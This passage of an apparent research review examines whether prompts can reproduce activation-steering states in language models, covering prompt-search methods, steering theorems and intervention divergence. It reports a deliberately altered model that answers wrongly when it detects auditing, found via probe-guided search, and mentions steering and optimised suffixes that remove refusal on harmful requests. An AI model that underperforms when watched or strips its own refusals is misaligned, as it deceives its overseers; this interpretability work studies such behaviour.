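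Thompson and colleagues measured fluency by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ per token, which is lower for more predictable text. Twelve-token excerpts from a large text collection averaged 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treated prompts below 6 as reasonably ordinary. They studied a neuron in Pythia 12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". A fairly natural prompt ending in "so for example" had a cross-entropy of 3.48 and produced an activation of 7.34. The highest activation, 10.16, came from a near-gibberish prompt with a cross-entropy of 8.16. The search also found the misspelling "exmaple", which a researcher would otherwise have to scan a great deal of text to find.

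The strongest activations don't show everything the neuron responds to, because many unrelated prompts also activate it at levels below about 5. The outcome also depended heavily on the random starting prompt. Over 60 runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6, so one failed run is very weak evidence that no suitable prompt exists.

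Steering vectors are directions in the residual stream, so Thompson and colleagues' tests on random directions are closer to the problem of confirming a steered state. They chose 50 directions in each of seven layers and looked for prompts whose activations pointed along them. With no restriction on the prompts, EPO did better than a search through 100 million tokens of text, but it did slightly worse when they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

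*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 205 sparse-autoencoder features and proposed two extensions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically uses GPT-4o to write new candidate prompts based on the current ones. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, along with some others chosen at random, and uses a diffusion language model to fill in the rest. The paper also tested GCG, the search method that EPO extends, and GPT-4o by itself. GCG has no fluency term. GPT-4o was given a description of the feature and the texts that activated it most in a large collection.

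The table gives their results for 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Activation is relative to the highest value recorded in the text collection.

| Method | Average relative activation | Features with a prompt in the fluency range | Beat the best collected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 | 95% |
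| EPO | 3.11 | 101 | 96% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 80 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 75 | 17% |

The relative activations need some caution because the recorded maximum must be wrong for some features. By definition, the collected texts should score at most 1, but one reached 35 when Graham and colleagues measured them again. The comparison in the last column doesn't have this problem, but the upper limit of 9 on cross-entropy is still generous. Graham and colleagues chose the range to fit human writing, and human ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy, but Thompson and colleagues set their limit at 6 for short prompts. *ADAPT* (2026), which presents another prompt-search method, reports that stronger fluency penalties made high activations harder to reach across all the features it tested, so its method applies them only late in the search.

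If prompts can push a feature well past its recorded maximum, then the boosts that Templeton and colleagues used may be closer to what text can produce than a text collection suggests. But a prompt that raises one feature to the boosted value will usually change many others. Matching that feature alone does not reproduce the boosted state, which is the original activations plus that feature.

A search can also satisfy its objective in an unintended way. In another of Graham and colleagues' tasks, EPO had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash". It inserted the word "shingles", which made the model more likely to predict "rash" in the sense of a skin condition.

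Graham and colleagues' tests on deliberately altered models provide better evidence that an internal target can help. They trained one model to answer science questions wrongly when its prompt indicated that someone was auditing it. When EPO optimised for the wrong answers, it never found a suitable prompt. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to detect the audit condition, and had EPO optimise along the probe's direction. The resulting prompts made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. However, training the probe required examples of the condition they were looking for.

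### A generator for any direction

EPO has to start again for every target. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, instead trained a language model to write suitable text for any direction $v$ it receives. The reward during training was

$$s(v, x) = \max_i \cos\big(v,\, h_i(x)\big)$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation that the unmodified model computes at token $i$ of the text. They call the generator a MAEM, short for maximally-activating example metamodel, and trained it for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B.

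They first tested it on natural activations from 400 held-out passages. After they subtracted the average activation, which otherwise inflates the scores, a single generated text reached a cosine similarity of 0.80 on average, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match in ten million tokens of existing text reached 0.60. The generated texts were also slightly more probable than the original passages, so the high scores did not come from gibberish. Each original passage would have scored 1 against its own activation, so a score of 0.87 for a synthetic target would be no reason to think that no closer text exists.

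The MAEM also worked on steering vectors, which were not part of its training. De Schamphelaere and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts and had a language model guess each concept from eight generated texts, with ten options. The language model was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for texts from the existing collection. Natural text can evidently show what a steering vector represents. But these texts produce activations that point along the vector, while a steered state also contains the original prompt's activation.

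Eight attempts activated 89% of 512 sparse-autoencoder features, and 64 attempts still left 6.5% inactive. Many of the failures were rare features or features for positions in lists and tables. Texts that activate these features do exist, because a language model that had seen examples from a text collection could write them. The generated texts were also less varied than the collected ones. Descriptions based on them covered only 38% of the other passages that activate a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on collected texts. As with InversionView, the set of texts can be too narrow even when every text in it is a valid match.

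### Descriptions are not inputs

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, also turn an activation into text, but the text has a different purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $t$ and writes an explanation, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training reduces the average error

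$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert t - R(V(t)) \rVert^2$$

The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the explanation already mentioned "rabbit", which the model then used as its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran the reconstructor on both versions. Steering the model with the difference between the two reconstructions changed the rhyme roughly half the time, which is evidence that the explanation described something the model uses.

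A good reconstruction doesn't mean the explanation would reproduce the activation if used as an input. The reconstructor has learned to turn descriptions into activations, while the original model would process the same words as ordinary text and compute something else. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran NLA texts through the original model, the resulting activations had cosine similarities of 0.64 to 0.74 with the target. These were below the MAEM's scores, and the texts were far less fluent.

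An NLA's explanation may also contain false details, such as the name of a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check explanations by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model was treating the writer as a native Russian speaker, even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They later found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in other languages.

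## Whether any prompt reproduces a steered state

Researchers can often find text that activates one feature or produces activations along one steering vector. A steered state is harder to reproduce because it combines the vector with the original prompt's activations, usually at every token position. Mishra and colleagues proved that almost surely no prompt reproduces such a state exactly, but their proof does not show how close a prompt can come.

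### Three theorems

The theorems cover the common case in which a researcher adds the same vector at every position of one layer. The steered activation at position $i$ is then

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i},\, s_i;\, \theta) + \lambda v$$

where $s_i$ is the token at that position, $\tilde r_{<i}$ are the steered activations at earlier positions, and $F$ is the model's normal computation with parameters $\theta$. The question is whether $\tilde r_i$ can equal $r'_k$, the natural activation at position $k$ of some other prompt $s'$.

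In the first theorem, the vector is random. The proof follows the one for injectivity, the result that different prompts almost surely have different activations. Mishra and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and define

$$g(\theta, v) = \big\lVert\, r'_k - \big(F(\tilde r_{<i},\, s_i;\, \theta) + v\big) \big\rVert^2$$

which is zero exactly when the steered activation matches the natural one. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set without volume. When $v$ is zero there is no steering, and $g$ is just the squared distance between the natural activations of two different prompts. The injectivity proof shows that this distance is not zero everywhere. A random draw of parameters and vector therefore has no chance of producing a match.

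A shorter argument works for a trained model. At the first token, the steered activation $r_1 + v$ equals $r'_k$ only if $v = r'_k - r_1$. There are finitely many prompts, so there are finitely many such differences, and a random vector almost surely isn't one of them. In the earlier toy model, with natural activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), only four vectors take (0, 0) to a natural activation, and one of them is the zero vector.

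Real steering vectors are not random. A difference-of-means vector is computed from activations of the model it steers, so adding it might produce a state that some prompt also produces. This happens in the extreme case where one contrast set contains only the prompt $s'$ and the other only the prompt $s$. The vector is then the difference between their activations, and adding it to the activation of $s$ gives exactly that of $s'$.

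The second theorem excludes such cases. It requires at least two prompts in each set, prompt lengths that vary, and no position at which all the prompts in a set have the same token. The vector is now a function of $\theta$, and because it is a finite sum of activations, $g$ is still real-analytic. Mishra and colleagues can no longer set $v$ to zero by choice, so they construct parameter settings by hand at which $g$ is not zero. If positions $i$ and $k$ differ, they set everything to zero except the vectors $P_i$ and $P_k$ that mark those two positions. This gives

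$$g = \big\lVert (1 - \zeta_k)\,P_k - (1 + \zeta_i)\,P_i \big\rVert^2$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the share of prompts in $D_+$ that are $k$ tokens long minus the share in $D_-$, and $\zeta_i$ is the same for length $i$. Since $P_i$ and $P_k$ point in different directions, $g$ can be zero only if every prompt in $D_+$ has $k$ tokens and every prompt in $D_-$ has $i$. Varying lengths rule that out. For prompts compared at the same position, the construction uses token vectors and, where necessary, an attention head that copies information from the first token at which the prompts differ.

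Mishra and colleagues consider these assumptions true of all practical contrast sets. Taken literally, the assumption about shared tokens is false for chat models, because chat software wraps every request in a template that begins and ends with the same special tokens. Researchers often read refusal directions at those final tokens. The theorem can probably be repaired, since a final token shared by all the prompts contributes equally to both averages and cancels out of the vector, but the proof as written doesn't cover this case.

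The third theorem is about a vector $v^*$ that someone has chosen to force a match at one position. Such a vector always exists, but the same vector almost surely gives no match at the next position. The proof again needs only one setting where the distance is not zero. If the model's activations are nothing but position vectors, all of length one and at right angles to each other, then $v^* = P_k - P_i$. The squared distance at the next position is

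$$\lVert P_{k+1} - P_{i+1} - P_k + P_i \rVert^2$$

which is 4 when the four positions are all different. To reproduce a whole steered run, a prompt would need such a coincidence at every token.

### Why exact unreachability proves little

The theorems hold for any nonzero steering strength. Suppose a researcher shifts (0, 0) in the toy model by a random vector of length 0.001. Almost surely no input reproduces the result, although a natural activation lies only 0.001 away. The same is true in a language model. It has a finite number of prompts, so their activations take up no volume, and nearly every point in activation space is unreachable, including points right beside natural activations. Even a random shift too weak to change a word of the output almost surely produces an activation that no prompt reproduces.

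The fact that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state is therefore not evidence that the state is abnormal or that the model processes it abnormally. It is also not evidence about behaviour. Mishra and colleagues write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but they don't prove this, because their theorems are only about activations.

Even the exact claim can fail on a real computer, because a small enough nudge disappears in rounding and the original prompt then reproduces the "steered" state. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover rounding. They repeated some experiments on a Llama model with weights rounded to four bits and got similar results.

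The theorems also apply to only one kind of intervention. They don't cover steering at a single position, or patching, where a full activation is copied from another prompt and so has an exact match at the site it came from. They don't cover removing a direction either, which is how Arditi and colleagues switched off refusal. A similar result seems likely for removal, because it leaves a component of exactly zero along the direction, which a natural activation would almost never have. The theorems rely on the injectivity proof's assumptions about training and position vectors, which many current models don't meet.

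### Looking for an exact match

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts. They used three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered each model away from refusal on ten harmful requests and towards an "evil" persona on ten open questions. They then ran the steered activations through SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers a prompt token by token from its hidden states.

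SIPIT recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token on steered activations, for every model and prompt. Processing many candidates at once introduces small numerical differences, so Mishra and colleagues accepted a token if its activation was roughly ten times closer to the target than the next best, rather than requiring a distance of zero. No token came near this threshold for a steered target.

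This test is weaker than it seems. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so it has at most one natural value for each token in the vocabulary. The failure shows that none of these values equals the steered activation, but it is weak evidence about later positions, where a different context might shift the activation in the right direction. SIPIT also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, which excludes any prompt that adds an instruction.

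As mentioned earlier, the tokens nearest to the steered activations mostly spell out the original prompt. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that steering shifts activations in a way that no other prompt can imitate, but simple geometry may explain it. Let $a$ be the natural activation for the original token and $b$ the one for some other token after the same prefix. If the steered activation is about $a + \lambda v$, its squared distances from the two are

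$$\lVert \lambda v \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert b - a \rVert^2 - 2\lambda\, v \cdot (b - a) + \lVert \lambda v \rVert^2$$

Both distances contain the term $\lVert \lambda v \rVert^2$, so strong steering moves the target away from both tokens. The other token is closer only if $v$ points far enough from $a$ towards $b$ that $\lambda\, v \cdot (b - a)$ exceeds half of $\lVert b - a \rVert^2$. A vector for refusal or for an evil persona need not point from one token towards another, so the original token can remain the nearest at any strength, although a longer prompt might come closer.

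The prompts with up to 64 compliant examples, described earlier, avoid this problem. The steered model wrote the answers in them, and Mishra and colleagues compared activations at the tokens of the new request and its steered response. As the number of examples increased, the distance from the steered state grew clearly in the Llama model and slightly in the other models and the four-bit Llama. The examples did not bring the activations close to the steered ones in any model.

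That is good evidence that many examples and steering produce compliance through different internal states. However, the comparison used raw L2 distance with no tolerance. Sixty-four examples add a lot of text, and the distance includes every change that text makes to the activations, even changes unrelated to refusal. The prompts might have moved the activations along the steering vector, but even further in other directions. Measuring the component along the vector separately would have shown whether this happened.

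*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports such a measurement for a different behaviour, emotional reactions, which are one component of empathy. The researchers extracted a direction for emotional reactions and compared steering along it with prompts that assign the model a persona. A cynical persona lowered the emotional reactions score by as much as 0.74, but no persona moved the activations along the direction by more than 0.055. These numbers are on different scales, so they need to be compared with the effects of steering. In Llama and Mistral models, steering changed the score and the position along the direction together, while persona prompts could change the score a lot with much less movement along the direction. At least for this behaviour, the prompts did not work mainly by moving the activations as the steering vector does.

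Mishra and colleagues tried three other kinds of prompt in less detail:

- GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its results, searched for prompts that would make the model write the steered response. It typically produced instructions that quoted part of the response and asked for more of the same. The model did not produce the steered response, and the activations did not match. The example they give is from a Llama model with eight billion parameters.
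- In a copying test, they showed the small Llama model a steered response and told it to repeat the text. It did so word for word, but its activations at those words still differed from the steered ones.
- In prefix tuning, they placed between one and 15 freely adjustable vectors, known as soft tokens, before the prompt. The best prefixes did not reproduce the steered responses, and neither did the real tokens nearest to them.

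The copying result most clearly separates state from behaviour, because the outputs were identical. The soft-token result is harder to interpret, because the theorems do not apply to soft tokens and a failed search over them is informative only if the search is reliable. In the published example, the response to the best prefix starts in the middle of a line of code, which suggests that the search had not worked well.

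### Looking for a near match

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, ran the kind of near-match search that Mishra and colleagues had left open. The search, called ActGCG, looks for a suffix, a string of tokens that follows the user's request. Between the request and the model's response there are always a few template tokens. Akar added steering vectors at these positions in four layers and recorded the resulting activations $t_{\ell,p}$ for each layer $\ell$ and position $p$. ActGCG then minimises

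$$L(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \big\lVert a_{\ell,p}(x, s) - t_{\ell,p} \big\rVert^2$$

where $a_{\ell,p}(x, s)$ is the natural activation when the suffix $s$ follows the request $x$. Like EPO, it uses gradients to choose replacements for single tokens, and it tests 512 candidates at each of 250 steps.

The main test used a vector that makes a model answer in German, computed as the difference between average activations on German and English versions of the same material. Akar optimised a 20-token suffix for each of 30 English requests to imitate the effect of adding this vector. On Gemma 2 2B, the suffixes produced German answers to 87% of the requests, close to the 90% produced by adding the vector directly. The suffixes produced German answers to 97% of the requests on two Qwen models and 100% on Llama 3.2 3B.

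The internal target also made the search more effective. When Akar optimised the suffix for a fixed German opening phrase instead, the success rate on Gemma was 37%. A method that matches only the angle to the steering vector reached 40% with one position and 53% with all the template positions. One suffix that Akar optimised on 20 requests together also worked on 73% to 97% of new requests, depending on the model.

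These rates measure behaviour, and this behaviour is easy to produce, since a user can simply ask for an answer in German. It is less clear whether the suffixes reproduced the steered state. During the search, the distance to the target fell quickly and then flattened after about 100 steps. Akar set no tolerance, so there is no basis for calling the remaining distance small enough to count as a match. Akar also warns that a close match does not guarantee the behaviour. Suffixes for steering against refusal reproduced the effect much less reliably.

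Another experiment tested the match indirectly. Akar measured how each suffix had shifted Gemma's activations at the template positions, then added that shift to a run without the suffix. If the shift accounted for the suffix's whole effect, the model should have answered in German about as often as with the suffix. It answered in German for 50% of the requests, or 63% when Akar doubled the shift. Using the average shift over all 30 requests raised these rates to 67% and 80%. Part of a suffix's effect probably bypasses the template positions, because the response can attend to the suffix tokens directly. However, adding the measured shifts at all four layers counts some of the change twice, because a shift at one layer carries over into the next.

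Soft tokens came closer to the target than real ones. At half the usual steering strength, 20 soft tokens produced German answers to 97% of requests on Gemma, compared with 53% for real tokens. When Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest real one, the model never answered in German. As with StyleGAN's enlarged code space, a larger set of possible inputs gives a better fit but no usable input. The success of the soft tokens also makes it more likely that Mishra and colleagues' prefixes failed because of a poor search.

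Akar's target is easier than theirs in one important way, because they steered at every position, including the words of the request. A suffix cannot change the activations of words that come before it, so Akar also optimised prefixes on Gemma. At the usual strength, prefixes that had to match only the template positions produced German 60% of the time, while those that also had to match the words of the request did so 33% of the time. The search gets harder as a prompt has to match more sites, which agrees with the direction of the theorems.

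### Starting from the prompt

Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction, starting with a prompt and looking for an intervention that has the same effect inside the model.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved that this is possible for a single attention head. The head's output is a weighted average,

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j u_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

where $u_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies, called its value, and $a_j$ is the weight it receives. Adding a prompt token $p$ adds one more term to each sum. Steering the last input token $n$ has the same effect if it changes that token's weight and value to

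$$a_n' = a_n + a_p, \qquad u_n' = \frac{a_n u_n + a_p u_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

For example, suppose the last token has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and the added token would have a weight of 3 and a value of 6. Steering then has to give the last token a weight of 4 and a value of 5, so that it contributes 20 to the upper sum and 4 to the lower one, as the two tokens together would.

One vector can make both changes if a direction in activation space affects the token's weight but not its value. The first part of the vector moves the value to the required average, and a step along this direction corrects the weight. Heads generally have many directions that leave the value unchanged, because they compress a long activation into a much shorter value vector.

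The vector is correct for one query, which is the vector that the receiving position uses to determine its attention weights. Zhu and Zhu show that it also works for a set of other queries, and that the error for a query outside this set is at most a constant times its distance from the set. The set tends to shrink as the prompt gets longer or the researcher steers more positions. When they tested this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, the error grew as queries moved away from the set, and it tended to be larger when the prompt or the steering covered more tokens.

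The result does not conflict with the theorems of Mishra and colleagues. Zhu and Zhu keep all the other activations fixed, while a real prompt token would alter the later tokens at every layer. They match the output of one head, not the whole residual stream, and explicitly do not claim equivalence for a full model. Most importantly, they construct their vector to match a given prompt, so the theorem does not provide a prompt for an arbitrary steering vector. Zhu and Zhu also report that their vectors correlate highly with ordinary difference-of-means vectors, which suggests that prompting and steering have something in common.

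Their behavioural experiments suggest a more practical way to make confirmation easier. Across four models and five tasks, they steered only the last prompt token, or a span of five tokens starting there, then let the model continue normally. This often preserved much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's general abilities. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Steering one token leaves far fewer altered activations to reproduce than steering the whole run.

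Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to imitate the effects of prompts in full models. They first took a response that the model had written under an instruction and, at each token, measured the difference between the activations with and without the instruction. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering cannot produce this pattern because it adds the same amount at every token.

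They therefore trained interventions whose strength depends on the activation $a$ at each token:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot a + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to steer at each token. One version steers a single layer and another steers all layers. The most faithful version is trained to minimise the distance between steered and prompted activations.

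Heyman and Vandeputte divided the distance between the steered and prompted activations by the size of the change that the prompt makes. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means that the steered activations are no closer to the prompted ones than activations without steering. They also compared instructions that differ in wording but not in meaning, which gives a tolerance for judging a match that the other studies lack. On sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the most faithful all-layer version of steering was closer to the prompted state from layer 10 onwards than equivalent instructions were to each other. By that standard, a prompt and an intervention can put a model into nearly the same state.

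But this was possible because the researchers trained the intervention on a prompt's activations. When they steered in a single layer instead, the score rose above 1 at that layer, meaning that the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. The score fell below 1 in later layers, where Heyman and Vandeputte suggest the model partly returns to its normal behaviour. This supports Mishra and colleagues' view that ordinary steering and prompting lead to different states, although the comparison covers only prompts that ask for the trait.

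In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) offer a reason for the difference. They gave models the same texts or images under two instructions and asked what kind of mathematical map turns one set of activations into the other. The simplest map adds one fixed vector to every activation, as steering does. More flexible maps can also rotate the set, stretch it or mix its dimensions. They then replaced an activation from the first instruction with its mapped version and let the model continue.

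In three language models and three models that also process images, adding a fixed vector made the output more like the output under the second instruction. Recovering the arrangement of activations that suits the second task required an affine map, which can mix dimensions freely. An instruction therefore does more than shift every input's activations by the same amount. A steering vector may capture the average shift and still put individual inputs where the instruction would not. This is another reason steered and prompted states differ, besides the fact that exact matches occupy no volume in activation space.

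### When only the behaviour has to match

A prompt claim requires only a prompt that produces the right behaviour, and prompts do well by that standard. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with many steering methods on 500 concepts for each of several layers in two Gemma 2 models. Prompting outperformed every steering method they tested. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero, so an unreadable response scores zero even if it is full of the concept.

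Heyman and Vandeputte later used the same benchmark and reported these scores for steering at layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer steering | 0.871 | 1.120 |

One method now scores higher than prompting, but it is trained on examples and acts on every layer. Difference-of-means vectors and sparse-autoencoder features, which interpretability researchers use most often to make claims about a model, scored far lower. On a test of formatting instructions, the all-layer version trained to match prompted activations scored below prompting on all four models. Heyman and Vandeputte found that for some types of instruction, training barely reduced the distance to the prompted state, and concluded that a single direction per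 layer was not enough.

The advantage of prompting also depends on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares steering with prompting on personality, sentiment and language at three levels of detail. Steering could match or beat prompting at the broadest level but fell well behind as the requested behaviour became more specific, while prompting worked about equally well at all three levels.

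Prompts can bring out most of the concepts that steering can, but this may not hold for behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid. Models aren't trained to refuse requests to mention bridges, but they may refuse a harmful request, and steering can remove that resistance. Benchmark results on harmless concepts don't show that a prompt can do the same, so a researcher who claims that one can needs to find a prompt that works.

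Prompts and steering can also be interchangeable in a more precise sense. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model both as changes in how strongly a language model believes that a concept $c$, such as a particular persona, applies to the conversation $x$. With $c'$ for the alternative, Bayes' rule gives

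$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

In their account, steering changes the model's initial leaning (the first term on the right), and examples in the prompt add evidence to the second term. Suppose the total starts at −4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Adding 2 through either steering or examples raises the probability to 12%, and doing both raises it to 50%.

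Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted one of five personas. Their Bayesian model's predictions correlated with the observed probabilities at 0.98 on held-out data. Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples are not equivalent, because they lead to different internal states. The two findings are compatible because the Bayesian model predicts only the probability of one answer, and very different activations can produce the same probability.

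*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large groups of steering vectors affect a model's behaviour in indistinguishable ways. If so, a prompt that is far from one steered state may be much closer to another that produces the same output. A search aimed at a single vector could miss a prompt that would support the behavioural claim, and perhaps also the claim of a functional match to the state.

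The evidence favours Mishra and colleagues' claim that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces the state created by adding a steering vector at every position. Whether a prompt can nearly reproduce it is still open. Akar's suffixes show that text can move activations towards a steered target and reproduce its effect, but neither that work nor the searches by Mishra and colleagues used a tolerance that would decide whether the states were the same. The closest match so far is between sycophancy prompts and steering in all layers, and it exists because researchers built the steering from the prompts. A prompt can often produce the same behaviour as the vector, so the lack of a matching state is a poor reason to assume that users cannot get the same output. However, getting the same output does not show that the model reached it in the same way.

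## When an unnatural state misleads about the mechanism

A synthetic activation can be evidence about a model's normal mechanism if the later layers process it as they would a natural one. This depends on how those layers work, and measuring the activation's distance from natural ones at the intervention site may not reveal it. Grant and colleagues studied how interventions push activations outside the natural distribution and when this undermines a claim about the mechanism.

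### Natural parts, unnatural whole

Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. A researcher takes two of them, which lie at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ from the centre, and combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The patched activation is at $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

This is about 41% further out than the edge of the disc, although both coordinates came from natural activations.

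Grant and colleagues prove that few regions contain the result of every possible coordinate swap between their own points. A region that does must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately, because a researcher can build any such combination by swapping in one coordinate at a time. Among convex regions, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify. The four toy activations from earlier, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), also qualify, since swapping coordinates between any two of them gives one of the four. In a real network, some values rarely or never occur together, so a swap can create a combination that the network rarely or never produces.

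The proof shows that some swaps must leave the region, but not how far they go. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match another. Difference-of-means vectors and sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B Instruct and DAS on Alpaca all exceeded the natural baseline. Grant and colleagues don't take divergence alone as evidence that a claim is wrong, since an intervention can diverge and still change the behaviour as intended.

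### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it lies in the behavioural null-space, where changes don't affect the output. This can happen when later layers use only part of the information in a coordinate, such as its sign. A swap may then give the coordinate a size that never occurs with the other coordinates' values, but that size won't affect the output.

The toy model shows why distance from the natural activations isn't enough to identify the harmful cases. Its output depends only on the first number, so the unnatural second number in the steered state, (1, 2), is harmless. Suppose a second network has an added unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1.5)$, where $y$ is the second number and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Natural values of $y$ never exceed 1, so the unit outputs 0 on all four natural activations, but it outputs 0.5 at (1,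 2). If this value increases a later layer's score for the same answer that the first number supports, the output changes as the researcher predicted, and the researcher may attribute the whole effect to the first number when part of it came from the added unit. The steered activation is the same distance from the natural ones in both networks.

Grant and colleagues construct a similar case with a difference-of-means vector. Their network has three ReLU units and chooses class A if the sum of the units' values is above zero. The vector from the average B activation to the average A activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

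| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering makes the network choose A in both cases. In the first case, the whole sum comes from unit 3, which outputs zero for every natural activation, so the result is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence from natural activations pernicious.

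They then moved the steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. Unit 3 became inactive and the network no longer chose A, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from divergence. But the same correction moves the second steered activation to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and removes its effect, even though that effect came from unit 1, which a natural A input also activates. The network does not choose A at this point, although the point is halfway between two natural A activations. An effect can therefore disappear after such a correction even if it did not come from a hidden pathway.

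Divergence can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, along with a number that depends on the context. With the first steered activation, the network chooses C once this number exceeds 0.75, whereas without steering it never chooses C when the number is below 1. A researcher who tests only contexts where the number is below 0.75 will see the expected A every time. Ruling out such dormant changes would require testing every context.

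Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim: a hidden pathway can undermine a mechanism claim but not an effect claim.

### A penalty on divergence

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train DAS. For each swap, they take natural activations from inputs that already have the combination of values the swap is supposed to produce. They average these into a target $h_{\text{CL}}$ and penalise the patched activation $\hat h$ for differing from it:

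$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h,\, h_{\text{CL}})$$

The total loss is the usual DAS loss plus $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$, where $\epsilon$ weights the penalty. On Alpaca, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

Another version of the penalty applies only to the coordinates being swapped. On artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 of noise, training with this penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007 along the meaningful coordinates, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Both methods were more than 99% accurate. The penalty also helped when training used one group of classes and testing used another. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence was associated with lower accuracy on the new classes, and it explained about 73%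 of the variation in that accuracy.

That is a practical reason to reduce divergence, but the penalty reduces harmful and harmless departures alike. This makes hidden pathways less likely without ruling them out, since even a small departure may activate one. To choose the target, the researcher must also label inputs with the variables whose existence the experiment is meant to test. Grant and colleagues say there is still no principled way to identify harmful divergence.

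### The dispute over dormant routes

Researchers were already arguing about hidden routes in 2023. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined patches that change an activation only along one direction $v$ of length one:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{trg}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{src}} - v \cdot h_{\text{trg}}\big)\,v$$

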